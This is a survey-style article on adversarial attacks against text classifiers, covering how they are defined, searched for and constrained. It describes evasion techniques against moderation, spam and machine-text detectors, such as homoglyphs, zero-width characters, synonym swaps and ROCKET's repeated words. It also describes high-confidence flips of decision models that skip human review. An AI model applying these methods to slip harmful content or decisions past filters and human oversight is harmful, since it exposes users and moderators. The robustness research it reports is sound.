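# Adversarial examples for text classifiers: how they are found under acceptability constraints and what they show about robustness

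## What an adversarial example for a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or legitimate, positive or negative, or allowed or forbidden. Most classifiers also return a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each possible label, and they choose the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. The usual limit is that a reader would still take the two texts to mean the same thing.

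Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, list content moderation, recommendation and misinformation detection among the uses of text classifiers on the web. Cloud companies such as Google and Alibaba also offer sentiment analysis as a service. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) assumes a typical setup in which a classifier monitors the posts on a website and may reject a post immediately. The newest related systems are decision models, which are language models that return a choice or a probability instead of prose. The best known is TypeSafe's Jev. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, report that services usually carry out such a model's decision automatically when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person. In one banking example, the software approves a transfer when the model's confidence is above 0.9 and defers when it is below 0.5. An attacker who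 can make the model choose a wrong label with high confidence therefore also avoids the human check.

### The definition

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, make the idea exact. Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original text and $y$ for its correct label. An altered text $x_{adv}$ is an adversarial example when

$$F(x)=y, \qquad G(F,x_{adv})=\text{true}, \qquad C_i(x,x_{adv})=\text{true for every } i=1,\dots,n.$$

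The goal function $G$ returns true when the classifier assigns any wrong label (in an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (in a targeted attack). Each $C_i$ is an acceptability constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the altered text with the original. These constraints can require that the altered text keep the original meaning, be grammatical, contain few edits, and show no sign of tampering.

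Their own example adds a single letter. A classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained neural language model, and trained on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews correctly labels the sentence "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive. (The paper's caption reverses the direction, but the predictions printed beside the two sentences are clear.) This meets the goal function, since any wrong label would have counted. It also meets the constraints, because the advice to the reader hardly changes, the sentence is still grammatical, the edit is only one letter long, and someone who saw only the second version would suspect a slip at most.

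A classifier's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether it has been fooled. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which another BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the classifier rates the line as negative with 100% confidence.

The three conditions do not require $y$ to still be the correct label for $x_{adv}$. The definition relies on the constraints for this, assuming that a text which keeps its meaning keeps its label. Morris and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may keep the meaning but change the correct label, in which case a classifier that switches its label has made no mistake. More often, the problem is that the tests used to enforce the constraints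 are imperfect. An attack program needs to check the constraints thousands of times, so it uses automatic tests in place of a reader's judgement. When a test accepts an edit that changes the meaning, the classifier's new label may be correct.

### Why text is not like images

Adversarial examples became well known through images, and the idea does not carry over well to text. In an image, an attacker can shift the brightness of thousands of pixels by amounts too small for the eye to notice. The attacker chooses the direction of each shift using the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on the classifier's error. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) names two main difficulties with language: the domain is discrete, and the altered text has to preserve meaning.

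There is no word halfway between "film" and "films", so a small step along the gradient in the space of vectors that represent words generally ends at a point that matches no word. The attacker has to replace whole words or characters instead, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the length of the text. With twenty candidate replacements for each of its ten words, the soundtrack review has $21^{10}$ versions, or about 17 trillion.

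The other difference between images and text is in what counts as an acceptable change. For images, a workable rule is that the change must be too small to see. With text, anyone who compares two different wordings can tell them apart. The closest thing to an exception is swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, which changes the underlying characters but not the visible wording. Researchers therefore have to decide which visible changes to allow, and they have made different choices.

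### A short history

Attacks on text classifiers predate those on image classifiers. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to spam filtering in 2004 and object to dating it from 2014, when work on fooling image networks drew wide attention. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) recounts two attacks on the spam filter POPFile that he presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he also used a hidden remote image to learn which messages had arrived. He found a small set of words that beat the filter, but only after sending 10,000 messages to a single user, and he called the method impractical.

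*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how spammers can evade filters that add up a weight for each word and block messages whose total exceeds a threshold. Words typical of spam raise the total and words typical of legitimate mail lower it, so a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and append "good words" until the total falls below the threshold. Without feedback from the filter, adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam through; with test queries, 30 were enough. *destroR* (2025) lists the main attacks on neural text classifiers from 2017 to 2020: HotFlip, which uses the gradient to pick characters and words to flip; TextBugger, which alters both characters and words; TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms; and BAE, which takes replacements from a masked language model, a model trained to fill in hidden words. TextFooler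 and BAE are still standard baselines.

### The four parts of an attack

By 2020 these attacks were hard to compare, because each came with its own code, test data and target classifier (the model under attack, often called the victim model). TextAttack, a Python library that Morris and colleagues released that year, builds every attack from the same four parts: a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. It includes 16 attacks from the literature. The table shows five of these, including DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which combines altered texts to produce new ones. All five can have the same goal, which is to cause any wrong label, so the table has no column for the goal function.

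| Attack | Transformation | Constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, word version (2017) | Swap words, guided by the gradient | Similar word vectors, same part of speech, limit on words changed | Beam search, which keeps several promising versions at once |
| DeepWordBug (2018) | Insert, delete, swap or substitute characters | Limit on character edits | Greedy, most influential words first |
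| Genetic attack (2018) | Swap a word for a near neighbour | Similar word vectors, limit on words changed, fluency according to a language model | Genetic algorithm |
| TextFooler (2019) | Swap a word for a near neighbour | Similar word vectors, same part of speech, similar sentence vectors | Greedy, most influential words first |
| BAE (2020) | Swap in a masked language model's suggestion | Similar sentence vectors | Greedy, most influential words first |

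These parts run in a loop. The search method picks a place in the text, the transformation proposes changes there, and the constraints remove any that break a rule. Each remaining version goes to the target classifier as one query, and the goal function checks the output. If no version changes the label, a greedy search keeps the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

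Separating the parts is useful because a high success rate can come from any of them. The TextFooler paper reported better results than the genetic attack had achieved, but the lead came from looser constraints. When Morris and colleagues held the constraints constant, the genetic search did better. Not every attack has four separate parts. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) trains a paraphrasing model to write adversarial examples directly. It keeps a goal and constraints, but the trained model replaces the separate transformation and search.

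### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker learns from the target classifier. At one extreme, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients, as HotFlip requires. Few outsiders have this access, but the main reason to study such attacks, as NIST explains, is that they test a system against the worst case.

With less access, the attacker can only submit texts, but each query returns a confidence score as well as a label. TextFooler works this way, and the scores help it a great deal. If an edit lowers the confidence in the correct label from 0.99 to 0.80, the attacker knows the edit is worth keeping even though the label has not changed. Assuming access to scores is often realistic. Roth and colleagues observe that most pre-trained models on the public Hugging Face hub report confidences, and Jev returns probabilities by design.

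An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a change has brought the text closer to being misclassified, because the label stays the same until it flips. *PivotAttack* (2026) works under this restriction. In one set of tests with a limit of 100 queries per text, it succeeded against one classifier on 51.5% of short film reviews but only 12.9% of Yelp reviews.

An attacker may also have no access to the target while building the attack. The attacker can then rely on transfer, finding texts that fool other classifiers and hoping they fool the target too. Liu and colleagues built adversarial texts against four classifiers of their own, then tried them on commercial sentiment services, using 100 Yelp reviews. The success rate was 75.3% against Google's service and 64.1% against Alibaba's. "No access" slightly overstates the restriction, because the method may submit ten candidates per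 review and counts a success if any one of them works, though ten tries is still very few.

Full access is called "white-box" nearly everywhere, but the names for the other levels vary. NIST uses "score-based" and "decision-based" for the attacks that *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls "soft-label" and "hard-label". Roth and colleagues note that their own attack, which needs only confidence scores, is grey-box under one published definition and black-box under another. It is safer to ask what information the attacker receives than to rely on the name. Biggio and Roli point out that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and from that roughly what data it was trained on and what kinds of changes might affect its output.

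### Two ways of counting success

Attack success rate is the share of attacked, correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack has tried to alter them. Suppose a classifier labels 160 of 200 test texts correctly. The attack goes to work on those 160 and flips 120. Its success rate is 120/160, or 75%. The classifier is still right on 40 texts out of 200, so its accuracy under attack is 20%. The 40 texts that it got wrong from the start count against it in the second figure and play no part in the first. In general

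$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Suppose a worse classifier is right on only 100 of the 200, and the attack flips 60 of those. It also ends with 40 correct answers and an accuracy under attack of 20%, but the attack's success rate is only 60%, which makes this classifier look more robust than the first.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate both depend on the particular attack as well as the classifier. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports a classifier whose accuracy falls from 76.83% to 44.28% under one attack, 27.58% under BAE, and 5.82% under the paper's own genetic attack. If the attacks changed only correctly classified texts, the corresponding success rates are about 42%, 64% and 92%. The genetic attack lowered accuracy the most, but it changed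 nearly twice as many words as the others.

Definitions also differ between papers. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) defines "post-attack accuracy" as the fraction of adversarial documents that the classifier still labels correctly. If those documents come only from texts the classifier originally labeled correctly, the first classifier above would score 40/160, or 25%, instead of 20%.

The gap is larger when the altered texts are checked to see whether they still deserve their labels. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked only decisions that a model had got right, then had two other language models label each altered text without seeing the answer. On film-review sentences, with the model choosing between listed options, the success rate against Jev was 93.9% before the check and 73.5% after it. On text-message spam, it fell from 81.2% to 64.6%. On the same altered film reviews,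 the rate against KEV, another decision model, fell from 70.2% to 34.0%. The check can err in both directions. For example, a good adversarial example might fool the checking models too and drop out of the count.

Even the checked figures look high compared with those of Hu and colleagues, who found that substituting synonyms or paraphrasing part of the input flipped at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. The two teams used the same version of Jev but asked it different questions and reviewed the edits differently. Hu and colleagues also scored each method separately, while Lan and colleagues counted a text as flipped if any of several methods, including misspellings, succeeded on it.

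## Deciding which changes are acceptable

The definition of an adversarial example does not specify the constraints $C_1,\dots,C_n$, so an evaluator has to choose them before running an attack. Without constraints, an attack on an abuse filter could replace an insult with a compliment and be scored as a success because the filter changed its label, even though the new label is correct. If the constraints are very tight, almost every attack fails, and the filter appears safe even though real attackers would not follow those constraints.

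### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds: meaning, grammaticality, overlap with the original, and non-suspicion, which requires the text to look unmodified. They use a line from Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", to show how each can be broken. The last column of the table adds the Levenshtein distance from the original, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one line into the other.

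| Constraint | Line that breaks it | What goes wrong | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The season changes | 4 |
| Grammaticality | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The verb has the wrong form | 1 |
| Overlap | Shall i conpp\$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? | Too many characters differ | 9 |
| Non-suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | A reader may suspect tampering | 10 |

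The word "gonna" gives the last line away. Morris and colleagues date its first recorded use to 1806, nearly two centuries after Shakespeare's death.

Overlap is the easiest of the four to measure, but it is a poor guide to the other three. A limit of five edits would allow the line that changes the season and reject the one that only changes the style. The scrambled line, meant to illustrate a large edit distance, is one edit closer to Shakespeare's original than the "gonna" line. Morris and colleagues recommend an edit limit mainly for attackers willing to misspell words. That makes sense because a reader can correct one wrong letter in a word more easily than five.

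A altered text is non-suspicious if a reader does not suspect that someone has modified it, according to *Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Human* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2024). This is a weaker requirement than the imperceptibility expected of altered images. It also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

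In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) also argue that some changes are more suspicious than others. One attack changed "graced" to "gaced" in a film review, which looks like an ordinary typing error. TextFooler made several changes to the same review, including turning "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies". An evaluator who wants a yes-or-no constraint has to set a threshold somewhere between these two examples. Tonni and colleagues single out altered names, inconsistent word endings and non-English words, which may be worth banning outright.

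Many papers still use the word "imperceptible", but its meaning varies. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks almost the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. A synonym swap can be semantically imperceptible even if readers easily notice the changed word.

Morris and colleagues classify attacks by the constraints they are designed to meet. Attacks that substitute synonyms are designed to meet all four, attacks that misspell words all except grammaticality, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences all except overlap. An attack may still violate a constraint it is designed to meet, because programs enforce most constraints with rough proxies such as embedding similarity.

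### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

An edit can keep the meaning and still change the correct label, as "wherefore" did for the classifier that dates English. The "winter's day" variation on Shakespeare shows the opposite problem on the same task, because its meaning is new but it is as Early Modern as before. A classifier that dated it as Modern would be making a mistake, but a meaning constraint would reject the example. The "gonna" variation keeps the original meaning but no longer has a clear correct label, because "gonna" and "thee" belong to different periods.

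A meaning constraint therefore reliably protects the label only when the label depends on a text's content, as it does for sentiment or topic, and not on who wrote the text, or when, or how. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) includes tests on a dataset where the label does depend on how the text was written, a set of product reviews labelled as original or computer-generated. If a program replaces a third of the words in an original review, a classifier that labels the result computer-generated is arguably right.

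The more direct requirement is validity, which means that readers give the altered text the same label as the original. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines it as keeping the properties of meaning that matter for the task, which for a classifier are those that determine the label. Chen and colleagues define it by the harmful content, so an altered abusive comment is valid if the abuse remains, however much the rest of the comment changes.

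A valid text can still be useless to the attacker. If an advertisement for watches becomes an advertisement for pills, it is still spam and passes a test based on labels, but it doesn't help someone selling watches. A spammer who only needs to get some message through can change the text much more freely than one who needs to deliver a particular message, so an evaluator has to decide which of them to imitate.

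### How the scenario fixes the constraints

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), the starting point is what a real attacker would be free to submit. The paper distinguishes five sets of rules:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an example and may alter it only in ways that nobody could detect.
- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker receives an example and may alter it in any way that keeps its content.
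- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may submit anything at all.

Most research on text attacks starts from a correctly classified text and measures how far the attack has moved from it. Of the kinds of attack that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish, only indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations start from an original in this way. They put email spam among the content-constrained cases because a spammer can write a message from scratch, with no original to stay close to.

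Which changes are acceptable depends largely on what the recipient wants. In one example, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they will put up with odd cropping, or with footage filmed off a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Morris and colleagues adapt the example to text with an illegally shared PDF, whose readers know that someone has altered it and do not care as long as the meaning is preserved.

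In phishing, by contrast, the attacker has to deceive the recipient. Tonni and colleagues note that cybersecurity courses usually advise people to look for errors and other signs of poor-quality text, and a phishing email full of strange synonyms might get through the filter but fail to deceive the reader. In other cases, the audience is neither an accomplice nor a target. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who posts compromising pictures of someone else, where onlookers only need to be able to recognise the person.

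Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes, and as of 2018 they had not found a compelling one. Subtlety can help an attacker, for instance by making an attack deniable or delaying its discovery, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change will usually make an obvious one. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary examples until the classifier gets one wrong. If a filter misses 1% of spam, a spammer who sends 100,000 unaltered messages will get about 1,000 into inboxes. A defence that makes the filter harder to fool with synonyms but raises its ordinary error rate could therefore leave its users worse off.

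### Do real attackers need to hide their changes?

Researchers usually hold that the changes must be hard for people to notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) makes this a requirement for adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues reject it for attacks meant to expose security problems. Someone sending abuse past a filter wants the message to get through and still convey the abuse, and a visible edit interferes with neither goal. They therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above small edits, fluency and correct grammar.

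They support this with posts from Chinese social media, in which people had changed characters or added irrelevant words to get past filters. They then built an attack called ROCKET from equally simple tricks, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping two letters, or adding distracting words at the end. To abusive tweets, which averaged 14 words, ROCKET added the word "peace" 180 times, a change no reader could overlook. With access only to the classifier's labels, ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of one collection of tweets and TextFooler on 10.4%. Human annotators also found that ROCKET preserved the abuse far better.

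This is good evidence that a crude attack can be effective, but the attack does not work well on every task. On two collections of spam, ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% and 6.5% of the time. A rule against repeated words could also easily catch the repeated "peace", so the result applies more to a classifier working alone than to a moderation system with ordinary safeguards.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue instead that when people will read the text, an attack has to be natural as well as valid, meaning that readers must believe a person wrote it. An invalid abusive message hurts nobody because nobody recognises it as abuse, and an unnatural phishing message makes its target suspicious. They also cite a fake news story whose altered names include "Donald Hobo". A reader who sees a name like that is unlikely to believe the rest.

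These examples support different requirements. The hate speech example supports validity, which Chen and colleagues also rank first. Only phishing and fake news need naturalness, because the attacker needs the reader to believe the text. Abuse works without being believed, and naturalness would not get an insult past a human moderator, who will remove it on recognising it, whether or not it looks tampered with. Chen and colleagues therefore have the better argument about abuse, and more recent work supports them. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) found that conspicuous layout changes could get harmful messages past automated moderation while leaving them recognisable to most readers.

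Dyrmishi and colleagues also object to crude edits because spelling and grammar checkers can reverse many of them. *Perturbations in the Wild* likewise notes that well-built systems often detect or remove suspicious edits before classification. An evaluator can account for this by attacking the whole system, including its spelling correction. Banning misspellings from the test would only hide the problem, and it would exclude edits like "mor0ns", a respelled insult that *Perturbations in the Wild* gives as an example. The paper also warns that researchers generally assume, without checking, that character-level attacks preserve meaning.

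Each side accepts part of the other's position. Chen and colleagues agree that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent, and they give fluency lower priority only where it conflicts with the main goals. Dyrmishi and colleagues write that the right criteria depend on the use and the threat. The two sides disagree largely about which attacker to treat as typical, and a paper can avoid the dispute by stating which attacker it assumes. Evaluation habits have been slow to change, however. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its tasks from Chen and colleagues' security benchmark but lists sentence similarity, fluency and added grammatical errors as its quality measures.

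Chen and colleagues separate the security use of adversarial examples from three others: testing how well a classifier handles varied input from ordinary users, explaining its decisions, and producing extra training data. Strict limits on changes make more sense for these three uses, which involve no attacker. For example, someone who plans to train a classifier on altered texts has good reason to want them fluent and correctly labelled, even if a spammer would not care about either.

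### Four scenarios compared

The table applies these arguments to four attackers. Morris and colleagues use the plagiarism checker as their example of a case that needs correct grammar, since the copied paper still has to pass as a paper. A teacher may read it too, so strange vocabulary is a risk. An edit limit would work against this attacker, who wants the wording to differ from the source. The other three attackers don't need one either, although many published attacks impose one.

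| Scenario | What must survive | Correct grammar | Limit on edits | No sign of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | The advertisement, link or request | Helpful; needed for phishing | No | Needed for phishing; otherwise only helpful |
| Abusive comments | The insult or threat, in a form its target can recognise | No | No | No |
| False news | The false claim | Yes, since errors make it less believable | No | Yes |
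| Plagiarism checker | The substance of the copied work | Yes | No; large changes help the attacker | Yes, if a teacher reads the paper |

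## Producing candidate changes and filtering them

Most transformations generate dozens of replacements for each word, many of them poor, and rely on automatic filters to remove the bad ones. In attacks that replace words, the filters mostly fail to do this.

### Character edits

The simplest transformations change single letters, as DeepWordBug and TextBugger do. The TextAttack library of Morris and colleagues also includes an attack that imitates typing errors by replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, and it leaves very short words alone. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant that swaps letters within a word, turning "noise" into "nosie". It changes only words of four letters or more, so that the first and last letters stay in place and the word remains easy to recognise.

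These edits work because they change how a classifier's tokenizer splits text into words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Noise" is a single familiar piece, but "nosie" is split into a few unrelated fragments, so most of what the classifier learned about "noise" no longer applies.

Look-alike characters (homoglyphs), such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", have the same effect without a visible misspelling. Zero-width characters, which also appear in real phishing, take up no space on screen and can split a word in two. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested homoglyphs on a detector of machine-written text, and 41% of the altered texts escaped detection. After a lookup table mapped each look-alike back to its ordinary letter, only 2% escaped. Replacing whole words was far less effective against the same detector. A search through BERT's suggestions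 found no useful replacement for 49 of 50 texts.

Cleaning up the characters does not always restore a detector's performance. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) stripped zero-width characters and applied NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that merges variant forms of a character, but one detector, DetectAnyLLM, recovered only to 61.4 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. NFKC turns a full-width "Ａ" into an ordinary one but does not convert Cyrillic letters to the Latin letters they resemble, which may explain part of the shortfall.

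### Synonyms from WordNet

WordNet, a lexical database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. An attack called PWWS (2019) takes its candidates from WordNet but pools the synonyms from every sense, so a substitution can change the meaning of the text. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and the only other word WordNet lists for that sense is "commend". The verb can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends not travelling during a pandemic, and for that sense WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS would treat all three as candidates, although only "commend" keeps the reviewer's meaning. Even "I highly commend it" is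 stiff English, and Chiang and Lee concede that a synonym in the right sense may still not fit the words around it.

Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 adversarial examples to see how often this happens. PWWS had produced them against a BERT classifier that sorts AG News stories into world, sports, business and science/technology. A program predicted the sense of each original word, and they checked in WordNet whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of the 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped, 20.2% got a synonym in the right sense and 75.4% got one in a wrong sense. Another 3.8% became a different form of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. PWWS had a success rate of 57.25%, which Chiang and Lee find unsurprising because so many of the replacements were questionable.

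These shares are approximate, and the paper's appendix gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the same case. Picking the right one of WordNet's many fine-grained senses is also hard for a program, so some right-sense synonyms were probably counted as wrong-sense. The examples still leave little doubt that the problem is common. To avoid cherry-picking, Chiang and Lee print the first and last successful attack in the data for each method. The last one for PWWS alters a report on the poisoning of Viktor Yushchenko, then a candidate for president of Ukraine. It changes "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" and replaces "blood" with "lineage" in a description of a scientist analysing his blood.

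The garbled text is no longer the same report, but it is still plainly world news, so a classifier that assigns it another topic is wrong. This error shows that the classifier handles garbled text badly, which is different from failing on a paraphrase.

Replacing one word at a time also breaks up phrases. Yang and colleagues give the examples of "New York" becoming "Fresh York" and "high school" becoming "tall school". Their attack looks up two-word phrases first, so it finds "Empire State" and "secondary school" instead. It also draws on HowNet, a database that tags each word with basic units of meaning. HowNet offers more candidates than WordNet, but they are looser, because two words can share a tag without being synonyms ("apple" has tags for both fruit and computers). If the word is a name, the attack adds as a candidate the most frequent name of the same type from outside the correct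 class. This is effective at flipping the label but preserves meaning poorly, since it can replace one company or city with another.

### Neighbours in a word-embedding space

TextFooler and the genetic attack take their candidates from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers and places words that occur in similar contexts close together. The genetic attack uses the 8 nearest neighbours of the original word, and TextFooler uses the 50 nearest. Antonyms can also be close neighbours because they occur in similar contexts. Yang and colleagues list "pricey", "cheaper" and "costly" as the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used embedding. Newer training data has not fixed this. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) compared freshly trained vectors with human ratings of similarity. In one set of vectors, the ten largest disagreements were all antonym pairs, such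 as "agree" and "argue", that the vectors placed too close together.

The usual remedy is counter-fitting, which adjusts trained word vectors to push known antonyms apart and pull known synonyms together. Both TextFooler and the genetic attack use counter-fitted vectors. Chiang and Lee tested these vectors on the words that TextFooler had changed in AG News stories. The 30 nearest neighbours of each word included no antonyms, but they included an average of only 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every 136 candidates. One headline, "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", became "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

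### Suggestions from a masked language model

A masked language model can supply replacements that depend on the sentence. In infilling, the attack hides a word and takes the model's most probable predictions for the gap. BERT-Attack takes the top 48, and the CLARE attack takes every prediction with a probability above 0.005, about 42 on average. In reconstruction, the word stays visible and the attack takes the model's top predictions for that position, which are meant to be closer in meaning to the original word. Chiang and Lee classify BAE as a reconstruction attack.

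The suggestions usually fit the sentence, but nothing ensures that they keep its meaning. If we hide the last word of "the food was good", "bad" fills the gap as fluently as "good". *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which "like" and "hate" could equally fill a gap in a sentence about a film. The table gives Chiang and Lee's averages for 30 candidates from each source.

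| Kind of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT infilling | BERT reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym, wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Some of the words in the last row are acceptable replacements. Chiang and Lee call these words mostly unrelated, but they did not ask people to rate them, and WordNet does not list every acceptable replacement. BERT's suggestions for "sets" in the spaceflight headline include "announces", which would work well there. They also include "lays", "draws" and "names".

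Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that the usual word-level attacks produce text that is neither valid nor natural, so they turned to a large language model for better candidates.

### Insertion and deletion

Some attacks insert text and leave every original word in place, as with the "good words" in early spam and ROCKET's repeated "peace". Yang and colleagues describe two later versions. One uses about 50 hand-written rules to produce a misleading sentence, which it adds to the end of a paragraph. The other searches for a fixed string of words, often gibberish, that pushes any input towards a chosen label. A masked language model can also insert single words if the attacker places the mask between two words instead of over an existing one.

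Deletion is less often used as an attack on its own. TextAttack has one recipe that only deletes words, but it is meant to measure how far a text can shrink before the label changes. Adding or removing a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, so insertion and deletion both need a filter that detects changes in meaning. Most tests of such filters cover only replaced words, and Zhou and colleagues list insertion and deletion as gaps in their own study.

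### What the filters are set to

The table lists the filters that Chiang and Lee report for eight attacks, except limits on the number of changed words. The similarity figures are minimum cosines, except for the genetic attack, which sets a maximum distance. TextFooler-Adj is a stricter version of TextFooler, with thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose to match human judgement.

| Attack | Candidates per word | Word similarity | Sentence similarity | Other filters |
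|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 neighbours | Distance up to 0.5 | None | Fluency |
| PWWS | All WordNet synonyms | None | None | None |
| TextFooler | 50 neighbours | 0.5 | 0.878 | Part of speech |
| BERT-Attack | 48 infills | None | 0.7 or lower, depending on the dataset | None |
| BAE | BERT reconstructions | None | 0.936 | None |
| CLARE | About 42 infills | None | 0.7 | None |
| A2T | 20 neighbours or reconstructions | 0.8 | 0.9 | Part of speech |
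| TextFooler-Adj | 50 neighbours | 0.9 | 0.98 | Part of speech, grammar checker |

### Counting edits

Character attacks usually rely on Levenshtein distance. DeepWordBug, for example, allows up to 30 character edits per text. A fixed limit is much looser for a tweet than for a long review, so some papers divide by length. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, uses

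$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{char}}(s,s_{adv})}{(|s|+|s_{adv}|)/2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{char}}$ is the number of changed characters and $|s|$ is the length of the sentence. Changing "film" to "films" in the soundtrack review gives 1/52.5, or about 2%. TextFooler averaged 7.6% in that paper and BERT-Attack 13.6%. For attacks on words, the usual measure is the share of words changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest a cap of 31% for TextFooler on film reviews, because 95% of the examples that their own scoring model accepted as valid fell below it.

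Counting is exact, so no input can make the count wrong, but an attack that replaces words needs another method to determine that "top" is a better substitute for "best" than "worst" is.

### Word similarity

The usual test compares the vectors $u$ and $v$ of the original word and its replacement, and accepts the swap if

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\ge\epsilon.$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The test is useful only if good replacements score higher than bad ones. Chiang and Lee checked this with counter-fitted vectors, comparing right-sense synonyms with one kind of bad replacement at a time. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the test accepts, and the curve plots precision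 against recall as $\epsilon$ varies. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

Antonyms were easy to separate, with an area of 0.980, as expected after counter-fitting. Random words were fairly easy too, at 0.900 for common words and 0.919 for rare ones. The area was only 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms, because the embedding has one vector per word, so "urge" is equally close to "recommend" in a film review and in travel advice. The area was 0.433, worse than guessing, for other forms of the same word, because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes grammatical errors.

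### Sentence similarity

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, so in principle it can take context into account. The standard choice is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which produces 512 numbers per text. The filter accepts an altered text when

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{Enc}(x),\mathrm{Enc}(x_{adv})\big)\ge\epsilon.$$

Published similarity thresholds are hard to compare. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* gives 0.5 for TextFooler, while Chiang and Lee give 0.878. The two figures probably describe the same rule, since an angle of 0.5 radians has a cosine of 0.878. Attacks also differ in what they compare. Changing one word in a long text hardly changes the text's vector, so TextFooler encodes only a window of 15 words around each change. BAE uses the same window but compares each version with the previous one instead of the original, so small changes can add up to a large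 difference from the original.

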